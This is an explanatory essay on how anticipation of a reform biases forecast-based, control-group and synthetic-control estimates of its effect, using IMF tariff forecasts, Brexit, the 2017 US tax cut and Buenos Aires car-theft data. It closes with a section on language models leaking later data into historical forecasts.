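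The report is less useful for evaluating a single country, because its tables and database contain only the reference forecast, which is 1.8% for American growth in 2025. For an American baseline from before the tariffs, an evaluator would have to go back to January's forecast of 2.7%, but the IMF attributes part of the cut since then to disappointing consumer spending.

The pre–April 2 forecast also leaves out only trade policy. It differs from the reference forecast in its assumptions about tariffs, uncertainty and commodity prices, so it presumably shares the same fiscal assumptions. Under those, most of the TCJA's temporary provisions expire at the end of 2025, but Congress extended many of them in July of that year. A gap for 2026 measured from this forecast would therefore combine the effects of the tariffs and the extension.

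### What a "no reform" forecast still contains

The forecast that left out the April tariffs still reflected some expectation of them. Between January and late March, IMF staff lowered their forecast by 0.1 points for each year. They attribute the cut to the first tariffs of the year and to greater uncertainty, some of which was presumably about what Trump would announce on 2 April.

The starting data had also shifted. The IMF notes that trade had held up mainly because Chinese exports and American imports rose at the end of 2024, as buyers probably stocked up ahead of tariffs. Even if a forecaster sets future tariffs to zero, her starting data still include those purchases.

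In May 2016, six weeks before Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union, the Bank of England published projections that assumed the country would vote to remain, with growth of 2.3% in 2017. The projections therefore gave a Leave vote zero probability, however likely the Bank's economists thought it was. In August, after the vote, the Bank cut its 2017 forecast to 0.8%, even though it had also lowered interest rates to support the economy. Statisticians first put growth in 2017 at 1.8% and later revised it to more than 2%. The first estimate was half a point below the May forecast, a third of the 1.5-point cut the Bank had made, and the later revisions narrowed the gap.

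By May 2016, the UK economy was already reacting to the referendum. The pound had fallen by about 9% since November, and the Bank of England thought the vote might explain roughly half of that. It also saw signs that uncertainty was holding back activity. A Remain vote would probably have lifted the pound and released some postponed spending, so a consistent Remain forecast has to include a rebound. The no-reform baseline B has no such rebound, because in that world nobody expected a vote.

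The rebound can bias the gap, but not if it consists only of postponed spending. In the earlier example, firms invest 109 if the reform passes. A forecaster who expects them to make up the postponed 4 if the legislature rejects the reform predicts 104 in that case, so the gap is 5, which is correct.

Suppose rejection would also convince firms that the government can't pass anything, including the lighter regulation they had hoped for, and that they would cut 3 in response. The no-reform forecast becomes 101, and the gap rises to 8. The extra 3 is a real difference between passing the bill and rejecting it, so it belongs in the answer if a legislator wants to know what her vote changed. But a researcher can't learn anything about the bill's provisions from it.

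A baseline that excludes a reform should also exclude the effect of expecting that reform on asset prices. A forecaster who assumed in late 2017 that Congress would reject the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act would have had to lower share prices to where they would have been without any talk of tax cuts. If she had lowered them further, because defeat would also have cast doubt on the rest of the president's programme, her baseline would have been too low.

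### Statistical forecasts from older data

A rule that uses only past outcomes has no access to news about a bill, so it avoids forecaster anticipation entirely. Botosaru, Giacomini and Weidner's version, whose logic the opening section outlined, produces what they call the Forecasted Average Treatment effect. An evaluator calculates it in five steps:

1. For each person, firm or state, she takes the last R outcomes before the reform.
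2. She fits a time trend to them. Its order, q, is 0 for a constant, 1 for a straight line and 2 for a quadratic curve.
3. She extends the trend to a date h periods after the reform, which gives the forecast.
4. She subtracts the forecast from the actual outcome.
5. She averages the differences over everyone in the sample.

With n units and a reform at time τ, the estimate is

FAT(h) = (1/n) · Σ [ yᵢ(τ+h) − ŷᵢ(τ+h) ]

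where ŷᵢ is the forecast for unit i. Suppose one state's outcomes were 10 and 12 in the two years before a reform, and another's were 20 and 19. Straight lines predict 14 and 18 for the next year. If the actual outcomes are 17 and 19, the differences are 3 and 1, and the estimated effect is 2.

Botosaru and colleagues ask for unbiased forecasts rather than accurate ones because errors are averaged across firms. For example, one method might have errors that average zero but are typically 3 points for a single firm, while another always forecasts 1 point too high. The second is much better at predicting any one firm. But over 900 firms with unrelated errors, the first method's error in the average shrinks to 3/√900, or 0.1 points, while the second's is still 1 point.

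An evaluator can make unbiased forecasts without the right model of the process. If outcomes fluctuate around a constant level, or drift up and down at random, any weighted average of past outcomes gives an unbiased forecast, as long as the weights are fixed in advance and add up to one. If there is also a steady trend, the order q of the fitted polynomial must be at least as high as the trend's. In one of the paper's simulations, outcomes rise by 1 each period. A constant fitted to the last five periods gives an estimate that is wrong by 3, while a straight line has almost no bias. A quadratic is also unbiased, but its unnecessary flexibility makes its estimates vary about 60% more than the line's.

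The rule still requires past outcomes free of behavioural anticipation, and flexibility does more harm here. Suppose investment was 100 in two successive years, fell to 96 as firms waited for a reform, and reached 109 afterwards, and that the reform's true effect is 5.

| Trend fitted | Forecast | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The last year's value | 96 | 13 |
| A straight line through the last two years | 92 | 17 |
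| A quadratic curve through the last three years | 88 | 21 |

The weight on the last year before the reform is 1 in the first row, 2 in the second and 3 in the third, so a more flexible curve carries more of the temporary dip into the forecast. An evaluator who chose a quadratic to avoid misspecifying the trend would estimate an effect four times too large.

Botosaru and colleagues' remedy is again to end the data before anyone is likely to have reacted, which reduces the gap to 9 under all three rules. The forecast must then extrapolate further, which increases its error. If each past outcome contains independent noise of size 1, a forecast from a straight line through two points has an error of about 2.2 (√5) one year ahead and 3.6 (√13) two years ahead. An evaluator who can average over thousands of firms can tolerate that error, but for a single national series it may be larger than the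 effect.

Botosaru and colleagues test the method on 36 American states that adopted no-fault divorce between 1969 and 1985, using five years of data from before each law. Without a control group, the forecasts show a decrease in suicide among women that is not statistically significant, which matches earlier research that used a control group. As a placebo check, the researchers pretended that each state had adopted its law up to three years early, and again found nothing significant. This check can detect anticipation, because an early response would show up as an effect before the law. But it is weak reassurance here, since a test that can't distinguish the law's own effect from zero could easily miss a smaller effect beforehand.

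### Control groups compared with forecasts

Using a control group instead of a forecast doesn't solve the problem either. Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini show that both methods require the same no-anticipation condition, which doesn't hold if people reacted before the reform. Forecasts have the advantage only when the reform also affects the control group.

Celli and colleagues measure that advantage in simulations on a map of American counties. A policy raises the outcome by 5 in each of 200 randomly chosen counties. It also raises the outcome in any county by 1.2 for each neighbour that has the policy. The average effect over all 3,109 counties is 0.77. An evaluator who knows which counties share a border estimates this average almost exactly with a control group. If she counts counties as neighbours only when their centres are within 30 kilometres of each other, she misses nearly nine-tenths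 of the affected controls, and her estimate is 0.41 too low. Two forecasting methods, one of them the trend method above, are off by 0.03 and 0.06 on average.

But those are averages over 200 simulations, and an evaluator has only one set of data. The forecast-based estimates typically vary by about 0.6 from one simulation to the next, which is more than the 0.41 error from the contaminated control group. The cause must be shocks that hit every county at once, because these cancel out in a comparison with a control group but are included in a forecast-based estimate of the policy's effect.

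The same weakness affects their application to real data. After terrorists bombed a Jewish centre in Buenos Aires in July 1994, the government posted police outside Jewish and Muslim institutions. An earlier study found car theft fell by about 75% on the protected blocks and changed little nearby. Celli and colleagues estimate the effect again in two ways. They first use blocks more than two blocks away as controls, and then use a machine-learning forecast for each block, based on its own recent thefts. The estimates are in car thefts per block per month.

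| Blocks | Control group, August | Forecast, August | Forecast placebo, early July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected (37) | −0.035 | −0.049 | −0.010 |
| One block away (161) | −0.085 | −0.035 | 0.051 |
| Two blocks away (226) | 0.023 | 0.064 | −0.012 |
| Further away (452) | Zero by assumption | 0.041 | 0.010 |
| All blocks | −0.011 | 0.029 | 0.011 |

Both methods show that theft fell on protected blocks, but their results differ on the total. According to the forecasts, the 876 blocks together had about 25 more thefts in August than they would have had without the police posts. Celli and colleagues interpret this as thieves moving to unprotected streets. It could also reflect a general rise in car theft unrelated to the police. The data begin only in April, so the forecasts had little information about the usual pattern for August. If the rise on the furthest blocks was part of a general increase,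 the posts prevented 0.09 thefts per protected block, nearly twice the estimate in the table.

The placebo estimates use a false start date for protection, in early July, before the bombing. Most are small, and only the one for blocks one block away is even marginally significant. Celli and colleagues take this as support for their main results. However, the placebo estimate for blocks one block away is larger than the August effect for the same blocks and has the opposite sign, and the one for all blocks is more than a third of the estimated total. The check also tests only how well the rule forecasts. Nobody outside the plot could have anticipated the bombing, so the case can't show how well either method works when people anticipate a reform.

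### Synthetic controls that start before the announcement

When no single country or state closely matches the one that adopted a reform, an evaluator can build a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of places without the reform. She chooses the weights so that it tracks the reforming place as closely as possible before the reform, then measures the reform's effect as the gap between the two afterwards.

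Anticipation can distort the weights. Suppose investment falls from 100 to 96 in the year before a reform, in anticipation of it. If the evaluator fits the blend to that year as well, she will give more weight to countries whose investment happened to dip at the same time. If their blend is 98 the following year and investment in the reforming country is 109, she will find an effect of 11 when the true effect is 5.

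Alberto Abadie, one of the economists who developed the method, recommends backdating, which means setting the start of the treatment before anyone could have reacted. In the example, the evaluator stops fitting a year earlier. If the blend then stays at 100, the gap is −4 in the waiting year and +9 in the reform year, for a total of 5. Backdating moves the early response from the baseline into the measured effect. If nobody reacted early, the gap in the waiting year should be close to zero, so backdating introduces no bias of its own.

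Starting the treatment earlier leaves the evaluator fewer years to fit, which makes it easier to find a blend that matches by luck. The blend must also remain a good match for longer. For Britain's referendum, she could start the treatment at the vote in June 2016, in February 2016, when the prime minister set the date, or in May 2015, when his party won an election after promising a referendum. If she chooses May 2015, an estimate for the end of 2018 depends on the blend tracking Britain for more than three and a half years, compared with two and a half if she starts at the vote. Anything that affects Britain and the other countries differently in the extra year goes into the estimate.

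Backdating also doesn't help if the policy affects the countries in the blend. Between January and April 2025, the IMF cut its 2025 growth forecast by 0.9 percentage points for the United States, 0.6 for Canada and 1.7 for Mexico, in each case partly because of American tariffs. A synthetic United States with a large Mexican share would have slowed along with the real one, perhaps by more, so the tariffs would have appeared to do little damage.

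### Asking a language model to forecast the past

An evaluator could also ask a language model to forecast growth in 2018 as if it were August 2017 and to assume no tax reform, but the model's training data includes information about 2018. In 2025, Alejandro Lopez-Lira, Yuehua Tang and Mingyin Zhu found that models could recall exact values of economic statistics from before the end of their training data, and that they used later information even when instructed to ignore it. Hiding names and dates did little to prevent this, because the models could often identify what had been hidden. The same year, the Federal Reserve economists Leland Crane, Akhil Karra and Paul Soto found that models mix first estimates with later revisions. When asked what was known on a given day, a model was likely to include at least one figure that had not yet been published.

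This hindsight is worse than ordinary anticipation because it pulls the forecast towards the outcome itself. If growth would have been 2.0% without the reform and was 2.8% with it, a forecast pulled halfway to the outcome is 2.4%, which halves the estimated effect. A model that had memorized every outcome would make every reform appear to have no effect. It would also have an excellent forecasting record, so a record that usually indicates a good forecaster would be a warning sign here.

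Songrun He, Linying Lv, Asaf Manela and Jimmy Wu have trained models only on text from before a given date, which removes hindsight. But the text published up to August 2017 includes a great deal about the coming tax cut, so a model trained on it may factor the cut into its forecast, just as a human forecaster might. An evaluator can instruct the model to assume that no tax cut will pass, but the resulting conditional forecast still starts from share prices and investment figures that the prospect of a tax cut had already affected.
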